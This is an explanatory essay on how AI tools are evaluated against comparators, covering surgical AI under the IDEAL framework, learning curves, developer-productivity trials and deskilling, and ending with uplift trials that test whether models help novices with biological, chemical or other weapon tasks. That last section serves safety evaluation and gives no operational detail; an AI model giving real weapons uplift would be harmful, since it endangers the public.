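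Surgical robots combine both problems, because their makers are adding AI to machines that already depend on the surgeon's skill. *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) gives separate recommendations for development, comparative studies and long-term monitoring. *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024), a summary of those recommendations, says that AI and growing autonomy make one-off evaluation "redundant" and that evaluation will have to be continuous. That goes a little too far, because a hospital choosing whether to buy a robot still needs a comparison with the operations it performs now, which monitoring alone won't provide.

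### One AI from idea to routine use

Saini and colleagues work through the example of an AI that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on brain scans to help surgeons plan operations.

At the Idea stage, the developer decides who will use the outline, how it could change an operation, and which results would be good enough to continue. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlines overlap:

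Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (AI's volume + expert's volume)

Suppose the AI and an expert each outline 20 cubic centimetres and agree on 18 of them. The score is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9. It would be the same whether the 2 cubic centimetres that the AI missed were a harmless sliver around the edge or a lump next to the part of the brain that controls speech. Saini and colleagues therefore also want developers to measure errors at the boundary and to define in advance which ones are unacceptable.

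During Development, the researchers train the AI on old scans, usually from one or a few hospitals, and test it on scans they kept apart. The expert's outline is the reference, but experts disagree with each other, so a second expert is a good comparator at this stage. An AI that matches the first expert as closely as the second does has little left to gain on this measure. The developer then freezes the model.

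The next stage is silent running, in which the AI processes current patients' scans as they arrive, but nobody treating those patients sees the results. Researchers can compare its outlines with the ones the surgeons used for the same patients, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. They can also see how well it works on blurred or incomplete scans, which curated test sets tend to leave out, and whether it finishes in time to be useful.

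Silent running can't show whether surgeons would plan better with the AI, because they never see its output. It also may not show whether the AI or the doctors were right when they disagree. Suppose a separate diagnostic AI runs silently on 1,000 patients and flags 20 whom the doctors had cleared. Researchers will learn whether those 20 were ill only if someone tests them again or follows them for long enough. Researchers also need to decide beforehand what to do if the AI seems to have found something dangerous, since staying silent could then harm a patient.

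In the Exploration stage, surgeons at a growing number of hospitals use the glioma tool under supervision. Researchers measure how long it takes to get an outline the surgeon approves, how often surgeons correct the tool's outlines, and whether the outlines change their plans. They also interview the staff. Comparing the tool with ordinary planning at this stage helps researchers design the main trial, but the pilot is too small and its users too unrepresentative to show which is better.

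In the assessment stage, researchers at several hospitals compare planning with a locked version of the AI against standard planning. They now measure patient outcomes, such as how much of the tumour surgeons removed, whether patients suffered new neurological damage, and their quality of life afterwards. Hospitals then monitor the tool for falling accuracy and rare errors, with preset limits for switching it off or going back to an earlier version.

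Few glioma tools have reached this stage. Saini and colleagues cite reviews that found high overlap scores, frequent reuse of the same public scans and little testing in live practice. They conclude that work in the field often stops at the first two stages.

### Where the analogy is weak

Surgeons themselves apply IDEAL unevenly. Ota and colleagues found only 14 original neurosurgery studies that cited it over ten years, and judged that five had applied it correctly. Olivier and colleagues looked at 104 studies across surgery that said they followed it. Together, these reported 425 changes to procedures, devices or the choice of patients, but more than a quarter of the studies mentioned none. Only six of the 104 were randomised trials. That low number makes surgery look worse than it is, because researchers who run large trials often don't describe them in IDEAL's terms. A separate review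 found 401 randomised trials of treatments for brain and spine conditions between 2003 and 2016.

A more serious weakness is that researchers have to judge for themselves which stage their study is in. One team called its study stage 1 although it had 37 patients, and another counted a laboratory simulation as stage 1 when it belonged in stage 0. Richards and colleagues add that stages 2a and 2b are hard to tell apart, because hospitals reach a stable procedure at different times. Olivier and colleagues complain that IDEAL has no practical definition of stability, which is supposed to trigger the decisive trial.

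Vagueness about when development ends can benefit a company. If a comparison goes badly, the company can say that the product was still in development, and if sales are good, it has no reason to declare development finished. Setting a rule in advance would partly solve this. For instance, the trial could start after 50 consecutive cases without a major change, though someone would still have to define "major".

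Hospitals often adopt surgical robots before the final stages of evaluation. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, a review, found that only Intuitive's robots had been through the full evaluation, and the company had had more than 20 years to complete it. For most of the others, the review had evidence only up to stage 2b. Even a stage 3 trial may not change much once hospitals are already using the robots. Zhang and colleagues note that hospitals kept adopting robots even though the randomised trial ROLARR found no significant advantage for robotic over ordinary keyhole surgery.

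In one respect AI fits the framework better than surgery does. Nobody can freeze a surgeon's technique, but a developer can freeze a model and give every hospital in a trial exactly the same version. Stability is then a decision, and the developer doesn't have to wait for it. (A hospital that rents a model from another company may not have this choice.)

The drawback of freezing is that the trial's results arrive late. The final results of the Swedish breast-screening trial came nearly five years after it began, and by then there was a newer version of the AI. Surgeons have had the same problem with stent grafts, fabric tubes that reinforce a weakened artery from the inside. Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2000) observed in *Trials and fast changing technologies* that the designs had been changing almost monthly. The British trials of this treatment recruited patients from 1999 to 2004,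 and their ten-year results came out in 2010, according to Imperial College London's page *Trial staff*.

### Testing something that keeps changing

Lilford and colleagues argued that researchers should start randomising early and adapt the trial as the technology changes, an approach they called a tracker trial. As Cook describes it, surgeons can refine the procedure or add new options while the trial runs, and the researchers record each change and allow for it in the analysis. Once the options stabilise, the study can continue as a conventional trial. *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies* (2008) adds that such trials have no fixed sample size and need repeated interim analyses.

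This flexibility can make a trial's results less reliable. If researchers check for a difference five times as the data come in, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, so they need a stricter threshold. Splitting the patients between versions also makes each result less precise. If a trial of 6,000 patients tests three versions of an AI on 2,000 patients each, the confidence interval for any one version will be about 1.7 (√3) times as wide as if all 6,000 had used it. Researchers can recover some precision by assuming that successive versions perform similarly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new data. But if an update has made the AI worse, that assumption could hide the decline.

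By 2009, nine years after the proposal, nobody had run a complete tracker trial, though Cook says the British stent-graft trials adopted some features of the design. The design may suit AI better than it suited surgery, because software can assign patients at random and log which version handled each case, whereas a surgeon has to remember to write down a small change of technique.

Platform trials take a similar approach with several products at once. Treatments can join or leave while the trial runs, and all share a control group. With 1,000 patients in each group, testing three AI systems in separate trials would need 6,000 patients, while a platform trial would need 4,000. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* recommends estimating whether the information from adding a new option would be worth the cost. It is safest to compare each system with the control patients who joined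 while that system was in the trial, since ordinary care may have changed since the trial began.

Health services can also make provisional decisions. NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, now carries out early value assessments of new technologies. *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary by a group that prepares them, says these assessments can identify strong candidates and rule out hopeless ones but can't settle borderline cases. It adds that companies have an incentive to charge the most a buyer will pay, which would make every product priced that way a borderline case.

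A hospital that adopts an AI after a good trial elsewhere probably doesn't need to repeat the trial. Bolton and colleagues interviewed surgeons and researchers about using established technologies in poorer countries, and one said the question was now "can we reproduce the safety results in this setting" rather than whether A is better than B. But of 66 people surveyed, 30 thought a local randomised trial was necessary.

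Whatever the design of the first trial, someone has to decide which later updates need new evidence. In the US, a company can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, setting out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Agreeing the tests beforehand stops the company from picking an easy one after seeing how the new version performs. IDEAL-AI goes further by returning each major update to the appropriate earlier stage.

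The right stage depends on what the update changes. If the developer of the glioma tool retrains it for a new scanner, repeating the locked tests and running it silently for a while may be enough. If someone wants to use it for planning radiotherapy, it should go back to the Idea stage, because different errors matter. Even an update that only changes the display, for example by shading the parts of the outline that the AI is unsure about, could change how surgeons behave. Silent running can't measure that, so the update needs a new live pilot, long enough for surgeons who had learned when to trust the old display to get used to the new one.

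## How do learning curves distort a comparison?

People usually get better with a new tool as they use it, so a comparison with the old method can come out one way in the first month and another way in the second year. A learning curve describes how results change with experience. Simple comparisons tend to mix at least three changes:

| What changes | Effect on an early comparison |
|---|---|
| Users learn the new tool | Favours the old method, which they already know well |
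| The maker updates the tool | Usually favours the old method, because improvements are still to come |
| The organisation adapts, for example by changing who checks the work | Favours the old method, unless the trial's sites get help that others won't |

Cook similarly distinguishes, in surgery, between the learning curve of a technology as its developers refine it and the personal learning curve of each surgeon. Waiting until the technology has settled deals with the first curve but leaves the second. People also get worse at the old method when they lose practice at it.

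### An invented example

Suppose that the old method has a steady error rate of 5%. With the new tool, a user's error rate at their *n*th case is

error rate = 4 + 6 × e^(−*n*/20) per cent

Cook, Ramsay and Fayers describe a learning curve by three features, quoted in Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*. These are the starting level (here 10%), the level at which performance settles (4%), and the rate of learning. In this example, the gap between a user's current and final error rates shrinks by 63% every 20 cases. The average over a user's first *N* cases is roughly

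average = 4 + 6 × (20 ÷ *N*) × (1 − e^(−*N*/20)) per cent

| Measure | New tool | Old method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the first 40 cases | 6.6% | 5% | What will happen to patients while staff are learning? |
| Rate at the 40th case | 4.8% | 5% | How good are users by then? |
| Average over the first 200 cases | 4.6% | 5% | Is switching worthwhile if each user will handle 200 cases? |
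| Final rate | 4% | 5% | How good is the tool in experienced hands? |

In a trial with 40 cases per user, the new tool would look worse, even though its users had begun to outperform the old method at about their 36th case. While learning, each user makes a total of 1.2 more errors than an experienced user would. An experienced user makes one error fewer per 100 cases than with the old method, so it takes about 120 cases to make up for the errors made while learning. If a hospital's staff typically leave after 100 cases, its average error rate will stay at about 5.2%, which is worse than with the old method, even though everyone who stays long enough does better with the new tool.

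If the maker updates the tool during the trial, errors may fall because users gain experience, because the tool improves, or both. Researchers can separate these effects if users start at different times. Comparing beginners with experienced users of the same version shows the effect of learning, and comparing equally experienced users of different versions shows the effect of the update. Both comparisons assume that early and late starters are similar, which may not be true because enthusiasts tend to start first. If everyone starts on the same day, experience and version change together, and researchers can't tell from the data alone which one reduced errors.

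### Robotic surgery for rectal cancer

The ROLARR trial, which found no significant advantage for robotic over ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, is an example of this problem. Its main outcome was conversion, where the surgeon has to abandon the keyhole approach and open the patient up. Surgeons converted 28 of 230 laparoscopic operations (12.2%) and 19 of 236 robotic ones (8.1%). After adjustment, the odds of conversion were 39% lower with the robot (odds ratio 0.61), but the confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.21, so the robot could also have made conversion somewhat more likely.

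The researchers had tried to admit only surgeons who were past the learning stage, by requiring at least 30 keyhole operations for rectal cancer, including at least 10 laparoscopic and 10 robotic. But many of the hospitals had bought their first robot at about the time they joined. The median patient's surgeon had previously done 91 laparoscopic operations and about 50 robotic ones.

Surgeons reported their experience before the trial and about every three months during it, which allowed Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, to add it to the analysis. Laparoscopic experience made no noticeable difference to conversions, which suggests that the surgeons had already mastered that method. Robotic experience made a large difference. For a surgeon with *r* previous robotic operations, their estimates follow

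odds ratio ≈ 0.56 × (50 ÷ *r*)^1.08

so the odds ratio roughly halves each time a surgeon's robotic experience doubles.

| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio, robotic against laparoscopic (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 (0.43 to 2.17) |
| 50 | 0.56 (0.27 to 1.18) |
| 68 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.95) |
| 100 | 0.27 (0.08 to 0.84) |

Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the original analysis compared surgeons' expert laparoscopic work with robotic work they were still learning, and that the robot has an advantage when surgeons are experienced with it. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the trial's main comparison. Patients were randomly assigned to an operation but not to a level of surgeon experience, so surgeons with 100 robotic operations may also have been more talented or worked in better hospitals. The researchers also assumed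 that all surgeons learn at the same rate, and their analysis rests on 47 conversions. Leaving out one influential patient changed the estimated fall in the odds ratio per doubling of experience from 53% to 62%. The pattern did hold when the researchers left out the most experienced surgeons.

The paper's headline figure is 0.40, the odds ratio for a surgeon who has done 68 robotic operations, which is the mean. A few very experienced surgeons pull that mean up. At 50 operations, close to the median, the odds ratio is 0.56 and the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Even after the adjustment, the trial doesn't clearly show that the robot helped the typical patient in it.

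### Which users to include

A stricter entry requirement might have prevented the problem. *Minimally Invasive Surgical Approaches to Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites estimates that surgeons need 32 to 75 operations to learn robotic rectal surgery, far more than ROLARR's minimum of 10. *Feasibility of robotic-assisted surgery in advanced rectal cancer*, a report on a later trial, criticises ROLARR for not defining robotic proficiency strictly. But there was little evidence about the robot's learning curve when the researchers designed ROLARR, and a higher minimum would have left them with fewer surgeons.

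Trials can also require surgeons to demonstrate their skill. Cook describes a hernia trial that required 10 keyhole operations and then another five under supervision. That seems better than only counting cases, because people learn at different speeds. But no fixed number guarantees that learning has finished. In a study of more than 7,000 men who had their prostates removed for cancer, recurrence kept falling with the surgeon's experience even after many operations.

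The choice of measure also matters. Studies of surgical learning have mostly looked at measures such as operating time and blood loss, but surgeons who get faster don't necessarily get better results. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* analysed a trial of cleft palate repair in 521 infants. Two surgeons who were new to the technique got faster over their first 30 or so operations. The rate of fistulas, holes that remain or reopen after the repair, was stable whatever the surgeon's experience.

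The statistical methods have often been crude too. *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* reports that 60% of the studies it reviewed compared earlier cases with later ones as two groups, while only 12% fitted a curve. Such a comparison can show that results improved, but not whether they have stopped improving, which a buyer needs to know.

Restricting a trial to experts answers only the question in the last row of the invented table. Many surgeons in ordinary practice aren't experts, so some researchers prefer to recruit a representative mix. In their 2023 paper, Corrigan and colleagues point out that the same learning curve can then make either operation look better, depending on how many of the surgeons are beginners. The mix also changes during the trial, so the average result may be out of date by publication. Corrigan and colleagues would rather design trials to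 estimate the difference at each level of experience. A health service could then limit a new operation to experienced surgeons, or have them supervise beginners. This aim is sensible, but the researchers admit that nobody has yet worked out how to design such a trial.

### Assigning patients to experts

Another solution is to let each surgeon do only the operation they are good at. In an expertise-based trial, researchers randomly assign each patient either to a surgeon who specialises in operation A or to one who specialises in operation B.

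*Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials* (Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues, 2005) argues for this design using a survey of surgeons in a conventional trial. The trial compared two ways of fixing a broken shin bone with a metal nail. In one, the surgeon first widens the bone's central canal (reaming). In the year before they joined, the surgeons who replied had done a median of 12 operations with reaming and two without, and 87% had believed reaming was better. During the trial, they switched 40 of the 498 patients assigned to the unfamiliar operation to the familiar one, and five of 510 in the other direction.

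The design's weakness is that it compares surgeons as well as operations. If the most skilled surgeons prefer operation B, B will look better even if the operations are equally good. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 such trials in surgery, psychotherapy and other fields. The median number of practitioners was six on one side and five on the other, few enough for one outstanding person to affect the result. Only 12 of the trials reported eligibility criteria for the practitioners on both sides.

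Only two of the 43 allowed for the fact that patients of the same practitioner tend to have similar results. Suppose that 110 patients are shared equally among 11 practitioners, and that differences between practitioners account for 10% of the variation in outcomes. The trial is then only as informative as one with

110 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 58

independent patients. An analysis that ignores this will give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

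Patients may not like the design either. The CRISP trial tried it for two kinds of heart bypass operation and struggled to recruit, partly because some patients didn't want to be assigned at random to an unfamiliar surgeon (Pike, Angelini and colleagues, 2013, *Recruitment challenges in surgical trials*). CRISP may have been unusual, since most trials in the 2015 review that stated a recruitment target met it.

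Devereaux and colleagues proposed the design for established operations, because a new operation has no experts yet. A new AI tool has no expert users yet either. Even when experts exist, a good result shows what other people could achieve after acquiring the same skill, not what will happen on the day they switch.

### Experienced developers with AI

Software developers trying AI tools for the first time are in much the same position as ROLARR's surgeons, with years of practice at the old way of working and much less at the new one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on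 each task. When they could use AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |

AI slowed the developers down, but they still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. A company therefore can't rely on its staff to judge whether they have got past the learning stage.

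The main dispute is whether the developers were just inexperienced with the tools. Becker and colleagues say the developers had "moderate AI experience", and include experience with AI tools among 21 features of the study that might have contributed to the slowdown. The trial gave the developers little time to improve, since each did about 15 tasks on average, only some with AI. An analysis like ROLARR's could compare the slowdown at different levels of experience, but 16 developers are too few for a precise answer.

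Inexperience would limit how widely the result applies without making it wrong. A company with similar developers and tools in early 2025 could have expected a slowdown of about 19% at first, but the trial couldn't measure what would happen after a year of practice. The comparator was also unusually strong, because someone who has worked on a project for five years needs less help with it than a newcomer does.

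METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Learning could explain the change from 19% slower to 18% faster, but so could better tools, since many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. Six of the original 16 developers were also missing from the second trial, and the intervals from the two trials overlap.

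The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. The first trial had paid $150, and METR thinks the lower pay also put people off. Those who joined held back some tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

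A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial will find a saving of 5%. The true saving is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

METR believes its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown. It is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding work back, but developers would no longer be doing their own real work, which was one of the first trial's strengths.

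### Better users or better tools

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tried to separate learning from updates. This working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its main measure was commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project.

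| AI tools adopted | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work under the developer's supervision | 140% |
| All of these and agents that work on their own | 180% |

In this non-randomised study, the researchers matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. This reduces hidden AI use in the comparison group, but anything else that made developers more active over the year could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

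Early results in this study favoured the new tools, unlike in surgery. Autocomplete users made 61% more commits in their first ten weeks, but only 36% more in weeks 21 to 30. People experiment with a new tool, and they often adopt one when they are already busy. To see how much this mattered, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters also had a burst of activity, then settled at 23% above their earlier level, compared with 109% for supervised agents. A trial of only a few weeks could therefore exaggerate the benefit of a coding tool.

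The effect of Claude Code, by contrast, was 186% in the first ten weeks, 140% in the next ten and 199% in the ten after that. To find out why it rose again, Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who had adopted the tool within three weeks of its release. Their gains shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, but rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose tool kept the same underlying model throughout, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that the later gains came more from better models than from practice.

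The timing is good evidence that the new model mattered, but it doesn't rule out learning. Accepting autocomplete suggestions probably takes less skill than directing an agent, so a flat learning curve for autocomplete is weak evidence that the curve for agents is flat too. Everyone in the Claude Code group also started at about the same time, so they all had several months of practice when Opus 4.5 arrived. A better test would compare them with beginners who used Opus 4.5 in the same week.

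The study also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the organisation. Supervised agents increased lines of code changed by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. For all the tools together, releases rose by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the stages where people still have to review the code and decide what to release. If teams speed up these stages, releases could increase even if neither the tool nor its users improve. A comparison made now may therefore underestimate the eventual benefit, though organisations may not adapt.

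Users may also learn to do different work. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month they first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some may have installed it because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. But if people take on harder or less familiar tasks once they have AI, comparing their average time per task before and after will understate what they gained.

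### When the comparator gets worse

A participant in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers have become slower at working by hand, AI will save more time in a trial even if it hasn't improved. That would bias METR's newer estimates upward as a measure of how much AI has improved since early 2025, while the missing developers and tasks bias them downward. The trial can't show how large either effect is.

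The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas. The study includes only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

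| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the confidence interval for the 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjustment for other measured differences. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational and can't show that using AI caused the fall. The review notes that the patients, the season or a longer-term trend could explain it, and that the study covered only three months on each side in one country. The doctors may also have chosen to use AI for certain patients, which would have changed who was left in the group without it. Three months also seems a short time for the 19 doctors, who were all experienced, to lose a skill, though they might start paying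 less attention sooner.

Other evidence is more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets the results of a longer-term study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as a sign that doctors learn from the AI. Learning and deskilling could both occur, because an AI that points out growths a doctor would have missed might teach some doctors what to look for but make others less attentive.

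If the Polish result is right, it changes what counts as a fair comparator. Suppose that doctors with the AI find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies (an invented figure). The AI adds 7.6 percentage points compared with the same doctors working without it after its introduction, but only 1.6 compared with how they worked before they had it. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the AI needs the smaller figure. The larger one is relevant to a hospital that already has the AI and wants to know the effect of a sudden breakdown. If the hospital removed the AI for good, the long-term loss could be smaller because its doctors might recover their skill.

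An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described one reaction to the study, without necessarily endorsing it: "who cares if more cancer is identified". That reaction is reasonable if the AI is always available and works well. The same expert replied that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it, and doctors who have lost the skill would be poor supervisors.

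Availability matters too, because the Polish centres still did hundreds of colonoscopies without the AI after they had introduced it. If a hospital uses the AI for a share *s* of its colonoscopies, its overall detection rate in this example is

30 × *s* + 22.4 × (1 − *s*) per cent

This is higher than the original 28.4% only if *s* is more than about 79%. A hospital that used the AI for half its patients would find adenomas in 26.2% of all its patients, a lower share than before it had the AI, even though the AI improved every examination in which doctors used it.

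Many trials would fail to detect this, because the same doctors use the AI for some patients and not for others. If using the AI weakens their unaided work, the control group's results get worse and the AI looks better. Researchers can avoid this by assigning doctors instead of patients to the two groups, as in the Kenyan trial of an AI assistant for clinical officers, so that the control group keeps practising without AI. They would also have to measure both groups before the trial, since doctors who have used AI for years may already have lost some of their skill.

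## Against what baseline should dangerous capabilities be measured?

Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. In these tests, a large improvement over the comparator is a sign of danger. A company selling a product such as a diagnostic tool usually gains from a weak comparator, but one that wants to show its model is safe to release gains from a strong one, because the more people can already do without the model, the less it seems to add.

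### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure dangerous capabilities with uplift trials, which test how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the comparator. The participants are usually novices, because the main worry is that AI will supply expertise that few people have. Some get an AI model, often with its safeguards switched off, and the others get ordinary tools such as a search engine. Testing people on the dangerous task itself would be unethical, so participants either do safe proxy tasks that need some of the same skills or write plans for experts to grade. Anthropic compares its models with the internet, which it considers "the most easily accessible alternative".

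Scores on written tests can't replace these trials. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory (METR, 2026). In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven leading developers, had reported such a trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

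### What the trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that stand in for producing a virus. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

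Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. When they later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

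Whether this is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend designing each trial around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Active Site's result makes a fivefold increase unlikely for the models it tested, but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

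The result is also specific to the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task included a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, and the original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having got it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and that the AI had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Lack of practical skill therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in the original study. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

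AI has made a much bigger difference to work that people can do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87), and 17% is about 3.4 times 5%. The trial was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

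AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, where the researchers had given both groups the key published paper. The internet group scored 0.58 out of 1 and the AI group 0.53. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, the uplift disappeared because the control group was slightly better equipped. On many of the other problems, the models alone did better than novices using them, so more practised users might have gained more.

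The largest study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Amazon. In it, 527 novices wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or an unreleased AI model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of attack. But the plans written with the model were materially better than those written with a search engine only for radiological attacks. Testing the model's answers alone would have raised concern about all four types. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds in a repeat test.

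The study's design could have exaggerated the uplift in one way and hidden it in another. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second, but no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional day. But Gupta and colleagues also counted an improvement as material only if it appeared both when people revised a plan and when they wrote one from scratch. The improvement also had to be at least a tenth of the scale and pass a strict statistical test. A model that helped a great deal with new plans, but not with revisions, would have been judged safe. Counting either kind of improvement would be more cautious in a test meant to detect danger.

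### An invented trial with three groups

All of these studies used a pre-AI baseline, meaning they compared AI with a world without modern AI. A post-AI baseline includes the AI models people can already use, so measuring it takes a third group. The figures below are invented.

| What participants can use (invented figures) | Succeed at the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% |
| Internet and the best earlier model | 35% |
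| Internet and the new model | 40% |

The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points on the pre-AI baseline and 5 on the post-AI baseline. The other 15 points come from the earlier model:

(40 − 20) = (40 − 35) + (35 − 20)

If a company has decided that an uplift of 10 points is too dangerous, the new model fails when measured against the first baseline but passes against the second. A later model with a success rate of 45% would also pass against the second baseline, another example of baseline creep.

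The post-AI uplift is also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 40%, a trial needs about 80 people in each group. For the difference between 35% and 40%, it needs about 1,470. A trial with 80 people per group would miss the smaller difference about nine times out of ten, and its confidence interval would run from roughly 10 points worse to 20 points better. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant uplift over existing models" even though the trial was unlikely to detect an uplift of that size. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to show instead that the effect falls within limits set in advance, much as a non-inferiority trial does.

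Anthropic ran a virology trial of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, participants made an average of 11.6 critical errors with only the internet, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with the new model. (*Section 2*, another unofficial summary, gives 6.6 for Opus 4.6.) Participants with the new model made about 7 fewer errors than the pre-AI baseline and about 2 fewer than the post-AI baseline.

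A post-AI figure assumes that people with bad intentions can benefit as much from the earlier model as the participants did. Active Site tested models without their usual safety filters, but the public versions may refuse dangerous requests. In the invented example, suppose that safeguards remove two-thirds of the earlier model's benefit. Someone without the new model would then succeed 25% of the time, and releasing the new model without safeguards would add 15 percentage points instead of 5. It is uncertain how much of the benefit safeguards remove in practice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people using AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

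The right baseline also depends on who controls the earlier model. If anyone can download it, nobody can withdraw it, so the 35% is a fair baseline. If it belongs to the company making the comparison, the company could still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. Including it in the baseline would let the company use its own last release to excuse the new model.

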